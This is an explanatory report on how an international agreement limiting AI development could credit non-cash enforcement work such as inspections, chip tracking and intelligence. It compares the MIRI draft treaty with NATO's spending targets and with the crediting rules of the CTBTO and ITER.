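# How to count non-cash contributions to enforcing limits on AI development

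## What work does enforcing AI restraint involve, and why count it?

In an AI restraint agreement, states agree to limit the scale or kind of AI development and to check and enforce those limits. No such agreement is in force. Enforcing one would cost money, but governments would supply much of the effort directly instead of through a common budget. For example, an intelligence agency might watch for a secret data centre, customs officers might open a crate of chips, and a ministry might let foreign inspectors into a building. These are in-kind contributions, meaning goods, staff, services, access or information that a state gives in place of money. Unlike assessed contributions, which are payments that members owe a common budget under an agreed scale, in-kind contributions have no common unit and can't simply be added up. A scheme for sharing the burden of enforcement must either find a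 common unit or leave in-kind work out of the accounts.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, talk about AI risk but have not agreed to limit AI. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described its aims on 10 November (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). The two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but none of these measures restricts what either country may train.

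Nine days later, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would "oppose any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The same report, Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, calling the lack of global governance an "enormous risk". Trump then met Xi Jinping, and Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

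The US and China remain at odds over chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November and that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The US now uses export controls against China, but under the kind of restraint agreement researchers have drafted, the two countries would run them together against outsiders.

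### Why proposed limits fall on compute and chips

Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters through a very large number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The total number of FLOP in a training run is its training compute. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty built around training compute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles with commentary on each, and is meant as an illustration for negotiators to rework.

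Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they settled for computation as a proxy. Computation is a convenient proxy because frontier training needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips from a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips used for AI. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to fabricate them, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain complicates this.

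In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give three reasons for tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, advances in distributed training will let many separate sites act as one, and chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate. The approach is to locate the chips once, by declaration and inspection or at the factory, and then monitor them.

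The draft treaty sets its limits in numbers:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Smaller runs need no permission.
- For models that predate the agreement, further training may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must sit in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

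The hardware limit supports the training limits by slowing unmonitored training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that can legally go unmonitored, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at 8-bit precision and half utilisation. Running continuously, they would reach the lower training limit of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is prohibited.

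These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below that partly as a buffer, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They use an estimate that it falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and someone has to enforce that restriction too.

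### What the work consists of

The draft creates two bodies. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China alone, adopts the budget and approves surprise "challenge" inspections. It acts by consensus, so either member can block an inspection. A Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General the Council appoints, keeps the registers, proposes changes to the technical rules and coordinates the member states, which do most of the enforcement work.

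| Work | What the draft provides | Force of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden runs | Parties use their own satellites, signals intelligence and other means; the Technical Body receives what they share | A duty as regards other parties; "encouraged, but not obligated" as regards outsiders |
| Opening data centres | Parties declare and consolidate all large clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, accept continuous on-site checks and admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours | A duty |
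| Controlling exports | Parties give 14 days' notice of chip transfers; sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to outsiders face a presumption of denial | A duty |
| Seizing chips | A party may interdict or seize chip clusters on credible evidence of work towards superintelligence, normally after sanctions and other pressure | A permission |
| Funding the common body | Executive Council members pay assessed contributions on a scale that the Council sets | A duty for Council members only |

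Catching smuggled shipments at ports is more routine than the seizures in the table. The export rules depend on it, but no article covers it separately. Each party must also assign a domestic agency to police restricted research, and must offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Much of this labour falls on states other than the two on the Council because foreign intelligence services may miss small clusters. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The treaty's limit is 16. Finding clusters that are over this limit but too small for a foreign agency to spot takes domestic reporting laws, sales records, police investigations and people who come forward, and only the state where the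 clusters are located has those tools.

### The gap between who pays and who works

Article III of the draft has one sentence on money. Members of the Executive Council would fund the regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale they set themselves. The Council would start with two members, so two states would pay at first.

Under these rules, the Netherlands would owe the common budget nothing, but it might have to admit monitors to ASML, since Scher and colleagues name lithography machines among the inputs worth watching. It would also have to refuse export licences to buyers outside the agreement. The commentary suggests that Taiwan adhere without signing, much as it now accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan would then host the monitoring of most of the world's AI chip fabrication. None of the fifteen articles assigns a value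 to this work.

The Technical Body could build a record of contributions from the chip registers, transfer notices and inspection results it would hold, and from the intelligence it would receive from the parties. But the draft has no rule for turning such records into credit, meaning an amount by which an in-kind contribution reduces what a member owes or raises its recorded share.

The wording of the general duty leaves another gap. Under Article I, each party "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by others to prevent superintelligence from being developed in states outside the agreement. A government complies whether it contributes two surveillance satellites to that effort or contributes nothing and stays out of the way.

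One defence of this design is that it keeps the budget under the control of the two states whose consent matters most, both of which would run independent verification efforts with their own intelligence services in any case. If those two did nearly all the work, they would supply both the money and the labour, and a ledger would do little more than settle accounts between them. This defence weakens as other countries do a larger share of the work, and Scher and colleagues themselves argue that a halt must extend to all countries to be effective.

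### Free-riding, and what a count would be for

The security that enforcement produces is what economists call a public good. One state can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and no state can be excluded from it. If no one trains a dangerous system, Portugal is as safe from such systems as the United States, regardless of how much Portugal contributed to enforcement.

Goods of this kind encourage free-riding, or taking the benefit while leaving the cost to others. Suppose a task costs the state that performs it *c* and is worth *b* to each of *n* members. The group gains whenever *nb* exceeds *c*, but a state acting for itself performs the task only if *b* exceeds *c*. With ten members, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3 each (invented figures), the task would produce 30 in total benefits, but no member would gain by doing it alone.

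For intelligence, Scher and colleagues answer that no duty to spy on outsiders is needed, because superintelligence would be such a grave threat that all parties already have a strong incentive to watch for it. In the terms of the example, *b* is very large. That is plausible, and if it is right, somebody will probably do the work, but the work won't necessarily be shared. With a benefit of 12 for each member, any state would do the task if the rest refused, but once one had started, the other nine would have no reason to join in. The likely volunteers are the states that already have satellites and large intelligence services.

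Free-riding also does more damage in some tasks than in others. If one agency finds a hidden data centre, every member benefits, so the group may lose little when other agencies do nothing. Free-riding on export controls does more harm, because smugglers can route chips through whichever member checks least.

A count of contributions would serve at least three purposes. No AI agreement uses one, so what follows is illustration.

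When dues are set, a state that hosts inspectors or supplies analysts could receive credit against its assessed contribution. Under the MIRI draft, most members would owe no dues, so the credit would be worth nothing to them. For it to matter to them, either more states would have to owe dues, or the credit would have to be published as a share of the total effort.

The draft obliges parties to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales and spot new clusters. If a hidden cluster turns up in a member's territory, the others will want to know whether that government was deceived or wasn't looking. A yearly record of what it had done would help them decide whether it was to blame. Without one, they would have only that government's own account and its rivals' suspicions.

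**Deciding who gets benefits.** Everybody benefits from safety from a dangerous system, but a coalition can withhold chips. Under the draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and its proponents list access to AI infrastructure among the inducements to join. But access depends on membership, so members have the same claim however much they contribute. The Council would ration only chip-making equipment case by case, based on the risk that the recipient diverts it or leaves the agreement. If the coalition counted contributions, it could make them part of that test, which would give members a private reason to supply a public good. This could also drive away poorer states with little to contribute, and a state outside the agreement is more dangerous than a member that contributes little.

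### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Any count has to settle what it is counting, and the candidates lie at different distances from the result that members want.

An input measure counts what a member puts in. If a government assigns forty customs officers to chip shipments, the input is forty officers. NATO's spending targets are also input measures. Inputs are fairly easy to document, but they don't show whether the officers found anything.

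An output measure counts what a member delivers, such as shipments of smuggled chips stopped or data-centre inspections carried out. It is closer to the purpose of enforcement than an input measure, but a member can raise its count by inspecting sites where nobody expected trouble.

The outcome is the final result members want, which under the MIRI thresholds is that nobody completes a training run above 10^24 FLOP. It is a poor unit for counting contributions. The Technical Body cannot distinguish a year without a prohibited run from a year in which someone completed one and hid it. Even when it is known that no prohibited run took place, the result doesn't show how much the forty customs officers contributed, because it also depends on everyone else's work and on the choices of governments that may never have intended to cheat.

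## Should a scheme count what members spend or what they deliver?

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has argued for most of its existence over whether to count what members spend or what they deliver. In 1953, four years after NATO was founded, President Eisenhower warned the European members that "the American well can run dry". NATO is relevant to AI restraint because it also exists to stop something from happening. The allies publish what each member spends but keep secret most of the data on what each can do. Since 2025 Spain has publicly rejected the spending target, arguing that it can deliver what NATO needs for less.

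### NATO's spending targets

In 2006 NATO's defence ministers agreed that each ally should spend at least 2% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. Heads of state and government adopted the figure at a summit in Wales in 2014, and also undertook to spend at least 20% of their defence budgets on major equipment and related research. But they promised only to "aim to move towards" the 2% within a decade, so any ally that raised its share at all was technically in compliance, according to Janes' *NATO leaders agree to invest 5% of GDP on defence and security* (2025).

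Seven allies met the 2% target in 2022 and ten in 2023, and NATO expected 23 to meet it in 2024, according to ICDS (2024), an Estonian defence think tank. At The Hague in June 2025, the allies set a new target of 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and 1.5% for a looser category of related spending, such as roads and ports. NATO expected five allies to reach 3.5% in 2026, according to its *Defence Investment Update* (2026).

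NATO officials and analysts refer to a triad of cash, capabilities and contributions. Capabilities are the forces and equipment an ally could make available, such as transport aircraft or a brigade ready to move. Contributions are what it sends on NATO missions. Cash is a measure of input, contributions are a measure of output, and capabilities fall in between, since a brigade in its barracks has been paid for but hasn't yet done anything for the other allies.

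### Why large allies might carry more than their share

In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser proposed an explanation for why allies share burdens unevenly. In their model, each ally decides alone how to divide its income between defence and everything else, and benefits from every other ally's defence as much as from its own.

Suppose, with invented figures, that any country without allies would spend 4% of its income on defence. Country A, with an income of 1,000, would spend 40, and country B, with an income of 100, would spend 4. Once they are allied, A's 40 also protects B. That is ten times what B would have bought for itself, so B buys nothing. A gains nothing from B and still spends 40, so it pays the whole cost of defence although it has 91% of the joint income.

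Under standard preferences, an ally acting alone always spends the same share of its income, *a*, on defence. In an alliance whose total defence spending is *G*, an ally with income *Y* and defence spending *g* keeps adding to that spending only while *Y* − *g* is greater than *G*(1 − *a*)/*a*. Here (1 − *a*)/*a* is 24 and A has already supplied 40, so B contributes only if its income exceeds 960, which is almost as much as A's.

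Real alliances are less extreme, but the model predicts that large allies will spend a larger share of their income than small ones. Some of NATO's history fits this prediction. According to Valbona Zeneli and Philippe Dickinson in the Atlantic Council's *Rethinking the NATO burden-sharing debate*, the United States supplied more than 70% of the alliance's defence spending through the 1950s and 1960s. In 2023 it spent 3.36% of its GDP on defence, while the European allies together did not pass 2% until 2024.

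Allies negotiate their shares of NATO's small common budget instead of each choosing alone. The United States pays 22% of it, about half of what its national income would imply, according to ICDS. The imbalance that the model predicts comes from separate decisions, and when members bargain over shares, a large member can pay less than its income would imply.

Poland doesn't fit the pattern of larger economies spending larger shares of GDP on defence. NATO estimated that Poland would spend 4.12% of GDP in 2024, a larger share than the United States, while Spain, a bigger economy than Poland, would spend 1.28%. Poland borders Russia and Belarus, and its tanks protect Poland before they protect more distant allies such as Portugal. To that extent Polish defence is not a public good, and Poland has its own reasons to pay for it. A table of spending shares therefore doesn't show whether an ally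 spends out of generosity or out of fear for its own security.

### The case for counting inputs

A government controls its own budget but not whether an enemy attacks or whether NATO launches a mission that suits the country's forces, so holding it to a spending figure seems fairer than holding it to results. Spending also comes in one unit, so a country with a navy can be compared with a landlocked one. The figures are published every year, long before anyone can tell whether the money produced a working air-defence system.

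Spending may also be a reasonable proxy for what allies care about. The defence scholar Jordan Becker has argued that inputs correlate "a lot" with capabilities. Deni (2023) reports this argument in *We don't really know which NATO allies are pulling their weight*, but disputes it.

A single percentage also gave American presidents something definite to demand. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in March 2026 that the whole alliance would not have reached 2% by the end of 2025 without the current US administration, and he named Spain, Italy, Belgium and Canada as countries that had been far from it (NATO, 2026). He had reasons to flatter Washington, and the rise from seven compliant allies to 23 also followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which would have raised budgets with or without a target. But it is hard to imagine the same pressure working with a list of classified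 readiness scores.

Spending figures are open to dispute. According to Rutte, every ally had reached 2% of GDP by the end of 2025. In June of that year, Janes applied one definition of defence spending to all 32 members and found that 11 had authorised less than 2%, not counting Iceland, which has no armed forces. Those 11 averaged 1.5%. Some of the difference arose because governments added money later in the year. The rest probably comes from what each government counts as defence.

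### The case against counting inputs

The 2% target is a share of GDP, so an ally can meet or miss it without any change in its defence spending. One that spends 20 out of a GDP of 1,000 meets the target exactly. If a recession cuts its GDP to 900, the same spending comes to 2.2%, and if its GDP grows to 1,100, it comes to 1.8% and the ally falls short. Spain's defence spending rose about 5%, from €33.7 billion in 2025 to €35.4 billion in 2026, but its share of GDP stayed at 2%.

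The measure also counts every euro the same. Zeneli and Dickinson point to pensions, which can increase a defence budget without adding much that the alliance could use. The 20% equipment guideline was partly meant to fix this, but it also measures spending, and a country can buy a lot of equipment and deploy little of it.

Deni, a professor at the US Army War College, compares Greece and Denmark to show that what members spend can differ from what they deliver. Greece regularly spends more than 2% of GDP on defence, and in 2021 it put 38.8% of its defence budget into equipment and research. Between 2014 and the time he wrote, Denmark averaged 1.23% of GDP on defence and put an average of 13.8% of that budget into equipment and research. Yet in Afghanistan Danish troops fought in the south, where some of the heaviest combat was, and suffered one of the highest casualty rates per head of population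 among the allies. Greek troops mostly worked at Kabul airport and in medical facilities. Greece had 3.34% of NATO's troops but supplied 1.2% of the allied force during the surge of 2010–12, while Denmark had 0.51% and supplied 0.56%.

Deni then tested whether the pair were typical. For August 2011, at the height of the surge, he took 24 allies (Canada and the European members with armed forces and at least three years in NATO) and compared each one's share of the Afghanistan force with its share of NATO's total troops. If spending predicted contributions, allies above either spending threshold would have supplied more than their share, and allies below both would have supplied less. He used spending from three years earlier, because money takes time to become usable forces. Sixteen allies fit this pattern. Of the eight that did not, seven had met at least one threshold but sent less than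 their share.

He also ran correlations for three missions, leaving out the United States:

| Mission | Period | What correlated strongly with an ally's share of the troops |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan (ISAF) | 2011 | Only its share of total NATO defence spending |
| Kosovo (KFOR) | 2012–2020, over 240 data points | Nothing, and no moderate correlations either |
| Eastern flank (eFP) | 2017–2022, 140 data points | Only its share of total NATO defence spending |

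Deni concludes that meeting the 2% target is a poor guide to who contributes to operations. The correlations support this less than they seem to, because they compare a ratio, spending as a share of GDP, with a total, the number of soldiers sent. A large ally that spends 1.3% of GDP will usually send more soldiers than a small one that spends 2.3%. Size alone would therefore make the 2% target look like a useless predictor and share of total spending look like a good one. The comparison of the 24 allies avoids this problem by measuring each ally's contribution against its own forces. In that comparison, the spending thresholds did somewhat better than chance, which would have got about twelve allies right. But it covers a single month, three years before leaders made the pledge. The evidence suggests that spending is a weak guide to which allies send forces and no guide to which take dangerous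 postings.

### Why counting outputs fails too

Deterrence is the output NATO wants most, and nobody can observe it. If Russia doesn't attack Estonia next year, NATO's forces may have dissuaded it, or Russia may never have intended to attack. Even if deterrence worked, no method exists to divide the credit between a British battlegroup in Estonia and an American submarine.

NATO tracks eleven burden-sharing metrics, two for inputs and nine for outputs, but it classifies most of the output data. Deni's reasons for the secrecy are hard to fault. Publishing the data would embarrass any ally whose forces were less ready than it had claimed, give Russia useful information, and weaken deterrence. As a result, public debate relies on the two input figures.

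The information NATO does release is often hard to use. In 2024 it announced that it had 500,000 troops at high readiness. Its force model sorts troops into three tiers by how soon they can be ready, which ranges from 10 to 180 days. Tony Lawrence, who wrote the ICDS brief, could not establish which tiers these troops belonged to or how many of them were European.

Members also do different jobs. Deni left the air patrols over the Baltic states out of his study because some allies have no fighter aircraft. Counting patrols would give those allies a score of zero, and counting infantry would undervalue an ally that mainly provides ships. Counting troops sent abroad is unfair to a front-line country, whose most useful contribution may be to keep its army at home.

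Deni proposes that NATO publish troop contributions beside spending and report casualties per head, so that the record reflects risk. Publishing troop contributions would take little effort because the figures are already public. But casualties reflect incompetence as well as danger, so an ally that protected its soldiers better would appear to have done less. Deni also expects allies to manipulate whatever figures NATO adopts.

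Capability targets are the most serious attempt at a middle way. NATO's planners work out what forces the alliance would need to carry out its defence plans, then assign each ally a list of what it must be able to supply. Lawrence considers how fully an ally meets its list a measure "with real meaning". Because each ally has its own list, members can also play different roles. But the results are largely secret. Lawrence found two countries, Denmark and the Netherlands, that had published summaries of their own reviews.

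NATO's spending targets are partly an estimate of what its list of forces would cost. In 2024, Lawrence cited a report that force targets for European allies would rise by about a third and would take around 3% of GDP to meet. By the following summer, NATO's figure was 3.5%.

### Spain's claim

Spain agreed to provide the military capabilities NATO asked for but rejected the target of spending 5% of GDP. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said Spain's armed forces had calculated that they could acquire and maintain all these capabilities for 2.1% of GDP, "nothing more, nothing less" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that spending 5% would be incompatible with Spain's welfare state.

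NATO and Spain settled the wording by letter on 22 June 2025, three days before leaders approved the new target. Rutte (2025) confirmed that Spain would have "flexibility to determine its own sovereign path" to the capability targets and the share of GDP they required, with a review in 2029. In reply, Sánchez (2025) accepted the summit declaration on the understanding that Spain was committing to the targets "on time and in full regardless of the share of GDP that it entails".

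Spain and NATO then described the exchange differently. The Spanish government announced an agreement with NATO to spend 2.1% (La Moncloa, *Pedro Sánchez's speech following the agreement reached between Spain and NATO*, 2025). NATO diplomats disputed that Spain had won an exception, SpaceWar reported. The next day Rutte said that NATO had no opt-outs or side deals and was "absolutely convinced" Spain would need to spend 3.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *New spending standard applies to Spain, too, says Rutte*.

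2.1% of Spain's 2026 GDP is about €37 billion and 3.5% is about €62 billion, so the two estimates for the same list of forces differ by about €25 billion a year.

Spain's argument is good in principle. Allies have different targets, wages and existing stocks of equipment, so it would be a coincidence if meeting those targets cost them all 3.5% of GDP. A common percentage can only be an average or a round number chosen for political reasons. But Spain's estimate comes from the government that has to find the money, and the targets are secret, so outsiders can't check either calculation. Spain also started from 1.28% in 2024, one of the lowest shares in the alliance.

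### From The Hague to Ankara

The argument over counting spending or delivery came back in July 2026, when NATO leaders met in Ankara. On the eve of the summit, Rutte wanted both. He demanded "clear, concrete and credible plans" for reaching the spending targets (Cook and Fraser, *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets*, 2026) and urged allies to "translate economic means into military capabilities" (Hürriyet Daily News, *NATO chief urges allies to turn spending into capabilities*, 2026).

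At his closing press conference, Sánchez cited figures on what Spain delivers (La Moncloa, *Press conference by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez*, 2026). He said that NATO's Defence Policy and Planning Committee had concluded in June that Spain had met its capability targets for 2026, with the seventh-best compliance of the 32 allies. He also said that Spain was the third-largest contributor of personnel to NATO missions, with about 3,000 troops. He added that 44% of Spain's defence spending went on new equipment, against a NATO average of just over 20%.

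These claims deserve some credit. Spain ranked seventh in total defence spending in 2025, so third place in deployed troops is better than its budget would suggest. They also show how freely a country can choose its comparison when contributions are measured by output. La Moncloa's *Spain in NATO* (2026), the government's briefing for the summit, ranks Spain third among European countries in deployed personnel, which isn't the same as third in the alliance. It also ranks Spain first in troops stationed abroad on the eastern flank and eighth in aid to Ukraine. Spain chose a different list for each ranking. For the most important claim, compliance with the capability targets, the briefing cites no published NATO document.

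A pass for 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either. Spain and NATO disagree about what the full set of targets will cost over the coming years, and meeting an early milestone is consistent with either estimate. Much of that 44% is also still an input, because equipment is slow to arrive. Spain's 35 special modernisation programmes run as late as 2042, so much of the money is committed to forces that don't exist yet.

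Sánchez cited the summit's declaration as support because, in his reading, it emphasized capabilities more than resources. The text partly supports him. The version printed in Secunda Tv's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara*, apparently a late draft with one sum still blank, states that the allies are acting to meet capability targets and gives no percentage of GDP. But it also reaffirms the defence commitment made at The Hague, which sets the percentages. El Español's *La OTAN presume ante Trump de inversión militar récord mientras España sostiene* (2026) reports that the allies also announced about $50 billion of new purchases, without a breakdown by country. No single government can therefore be judged to have broken that promise.

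Donald Trump judged Spain by neither what it spent nor what it delivered. During the summit he called it a "terrible ally". On the flight home he said it had redeemed itself. He later claimed, without giving details, that it had agreed to his demands on payment, but Spain's defence minister said Spain had not changed.

Félix Arteaga and Luis Simón, analysts at Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, told El Español that the summit did not accuse Spain of breaking any commitment. But they said Spain will find it harder to take on more without spending more as the United States withdraws forces from Europe and others have to replace them. The 2029 review should show whether 2.1% was enough, if the targets haven't changed by then.

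### Which lessons carry over to AI restraint

A defence-style spending ratio would work badly for AI restraint. Military power costs roughly in proportion to its size, so a large defence budget at least suggests a large army, but much of the work of restraining AI has no such link between cost and effect. The Dutch officials who decide whether a lithography machine may leave the country cost very little, yet their control over those exports matters more than most states' entire enforcement budgets could. Their work would count for almost nothing toward a target set as a share of GDP. Counting inputs such as money and staff is still useful as an early warning, because a state that has assigned nobody to trace chips almost certainly isn't tracing them.

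Capability targets carry over better. NATO checks in peacetime whether an ally has the brigade it promised. Members of a restraint agreement could likewise specify what each must be able to do, such as admit inspectors to any site within 24 hours or account for every chip on its register. The technical body could test these abilities with unannounced drills. Nobody has tried this for AI, so these targets are only illustrations. Drills would also miss the hardest case, a government that can find a covert training run in its territory but chooses not to.

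Secrecy would be a worse problem for an agreement to limit AI than it is for NATO. The allies hide their readiness data from Russia but can share it among themselves. In an agreement built around the United States and China, each country's main rival would be a fellow member, and the body that counts contributions would answer to both.

Olson and Zeckhauser's model may also apply more strongly to AI than to NATO. Poland spends heavily on defense because its army protects Polish territory first. If a dangerous AI system would threaten every country, no state has its own front line to defend, so a smaller member has less private reason to do more than it must. NATO's members also had warnings, and most of them reached 2% of GDP only after Russia invaded Ukraine. With AI, the first visible sign that enforcement had failed might be the finished system.

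That makes the timing of reviews important. Spain and NATO could wait four years, until 2029, to settle their disagreement. But at the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft treaty assumes, in four years an ability that now takes a training run at the prohibited level would take one barely large enough to need permission. A member that promised to deliver by its own cheaper method would therefore have to show results within months.

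## How do international bodies credit contributions that are not money?

Several international arrangements put a money value on non-cash contributions. The nuclear test-ban organisation deducts the approved cost of a monitoring station from a member's dues, up to a limit. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, assigns a fixed value to each component its members supply. The United Nations pays countries a standard monthly rate for peacekeepers and their equipment. The United States and South Korea negotiate a lump sum for South Korea's share of the cost of stationing US troops there, which South Korea pays partly in labour, buildings and services. These precedents all come from other fields. The test-ban organisation is the closest to limits on AI development, because its members help detect something they have agreed not to do. NATO does not need to value an ally's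 frigates in euros, because supplying them does not reduce what the ally owes.

### A capped discount at the test-ban organisation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It hasn't entered into force, but a Preparatory Commission of the states that signed it (the CTBTO) already operates its detection network, the International Monitoring System. The network's stations pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. States own and run the stations, usually on their own territory, and the CTBTO covers much of the cost from members' dues.

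Article IV of the treaty, as printed in the Irish Treaty Series (2000), lists what the organisation pays for. At the main stations, it pays for construction, upgrades, operation and sending the data. At the auxiliary seismic stations, it covers fewer things and does not pay for routine operation, so the hosts pay most of that cost.

Under paragraph 22, a state may pay to build or upgrade a station itself, and the organisation compensates it by reducing its assessed contribution. The reduction can't exceed 50% of the state's assessed contribution in any year, but the state can spread it over several years. It can also share the reduction with another member, if the two agree and the treaty's Executive Council concurs. Only building and upgrading qualify. A state gets no reduction for running an auxiliary station, however long it does so, or for detecting a test with its own satellites, although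 the treaty allows it to use that evidence.

CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules of the Preparatory Commission* call this discount a "reduced assessment" and set out how to claim it:

1. At least three weeks before the session that first considers the draft budget, the state sends in a description of the work, a cost estimate, and start and finish dates. The Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat, circulates the request to all members and reports whether the draft budget includes the work.
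2. The state confirms its claim before the later session that adopts the budget. The Executive Secretary evaluates the cost, taking account of value for money, and makes a recommendation. The Commission decides.
3. Before work starts, the state submits a detailed plan, again with costs, and the secretariat checks that it is feasible.
4. During the work, the state reports every six months, with accounts, and gives an assurance that the station will be fit to certify.
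5. When the state finishes, it settles the final cost with the secretariat. They use the six-monthly accounts and the secretariat's experience of costs at other stations. The secretariat can't accept more than the Commission first approved unless the Commission authorises it.
6. The secretariat certifies the station, and the credit appears on the state's next annual bill.

Meanwhile, the state must keep paying its dues in full. The secretariat sets part of that money aside in a sub-account for the claim and later draws the credit from it. The other members don't have to make up a shortfall, because the budget already included the station and would otherwise have paid a contractor to build it. The secretariat releases the credit only when the state has paid its dues up to and including the year for which the Commission approved the claim.

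Suppose, with invented figures, that a state owes $1 million a year and gets approval for a $1.8 million station. The station ends up costing $2.1 million, and the state bears the extra $300,000. After certification, its dues fall by $500,000 a year for three years and by $300,000 in the fourth. A poorer state with dues of $100,000 could save only $50,000 a year, so it would need 36 years to recover the same $1.8 million. The regulation on reduced assessments does not provide for interest. The poorer state could share its credit with a member that pays larger dues, but would want something in return.

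The approved amount is a ceiling, so if the station costs less than planned, the credit falls too. A state therefore has little reason to spend less than the ceiling and some reason to ask for a high one at the start. The secretariat's main defence against inflated requests is that it has paid for similar stations elsewhere. The treaty also obliges it to keep a clear account of the cost of each facility. Donors of military aid, by contrast, have often valued their own contributions. A technical body for AI could build up similar cost benchmarks for items it bought repeatedly, such as cameras and seals for declared data centres, but it would have none for the first item of a new kind.

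The treaty gives no reason for the 50% cap. A likely one is that the organisation can't pay analysts' salaries with monitoring stations, so it needs some cash from every member. States that pay in cash probably also take more interest in how the secretariat spends it.

These rules don't show how often states and the secretariat have disagreed over costs. The drafters seem to have expected some disputes, because they provided for the full Commission to hear them both before the work starts and when the final cost is settled. The weaknesses visible in the rules are delay and the small value of the credit to states with small dues.

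A state can also build or upgrade a station as a gift. It submits a work plan, reports every six months and meets the same certification standard, but it doesn't have to supply the cost accounts required of a state claiming the discount. Unlike the discount, the gift doesn't lower the state's dues; at most, it raises the state's recorded share. The Executive Secretary reports the gift to the Commission and discloses the value of all in-kind gifts in a note to the financial statements.

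Gifts can still cost the other members money, because the common budget can cover a donated station's later costs once the station is certified. The secretariat therefore estimates those costs in advance, and the Commission must consent before the Executive Secretary accepts any gift that could add to the Commission's liabilities. The same problem would arise if a rich member of an AI restraint agreement donated monitoring equipment that the technical body then had to maintain for decades.

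### Fixed values at ITER

ITER's members are China, the European Union (through its nuclear body, Euratom), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The EU, which hosts the project, bears 5/11 of the construction cost, and each of the others bears 1/11. Members provide about 90% of the components in kind, according to Loarte (2026) in *Future with Fusion Energy*.

The members of ITER, the international fusion project, agreed on what the work was worth before they started. The ITER treaty (English text on Garant, a Russian legal database) ties each member's contribution to a separate document called "Value Estimates". The European Commission listed that document among those agreed in the treaty negotiations.

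The values are in the ITER Unit of Account, a currency that exists only in ITER's books. One unit equalled $1,000 in January 1989. ITER adjusts it each year with a European inflation index, and it was worth €1,975.41 in 2023 and €2,082.08 in 2024. The ITER Organization explains on its website that manufacturing costs vary widely between countries and that exchange rates, wages and material prices can change a lot over a decade. If members received credit for what they spent, a high-wage country would earn more credit than a low-wage one for an identical magnet.

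For each component, ITER and the member's national agency sign a procurement arrangement that states the component's value in these units. The member requests credit as it completes agreed stages of the work, and ITER records the credit after validating each stage. A component valued at 10,000 units therefore earned the member about €20.8 million in credit at the 2024 rate, whether it cost €15 million or €60 million to make. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* defends using agreed values "in the absence of a better means" of establishing the components' fair value. Most of the components are the first of their kind and have no market price.

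ITER recorded €386 million of cash contributions and €216 million of in-kind contributions in 2024, so in-kind work made up about 36% of the total. In 2023 it recorded €541 million in cash and €82 million in kind, an in-kind share of about 13%. In-kind credit more than doubled partly because ITER records it when milestones are met. A member might work steadily for three years and receive most of its credit in the last, so comparing members in a single year reflects delivery dates as much as effort.

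Under this system, each member bears its own overruns. In 2005 the United States expected its 9.09% share of construction to cost $1.122 billion. By 2014 the estimate had risen to $3.915 billion, according to the American Institute of Physics' account of *Fusion Energy* (2014), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office. The United States earned no additional credit for the increase.

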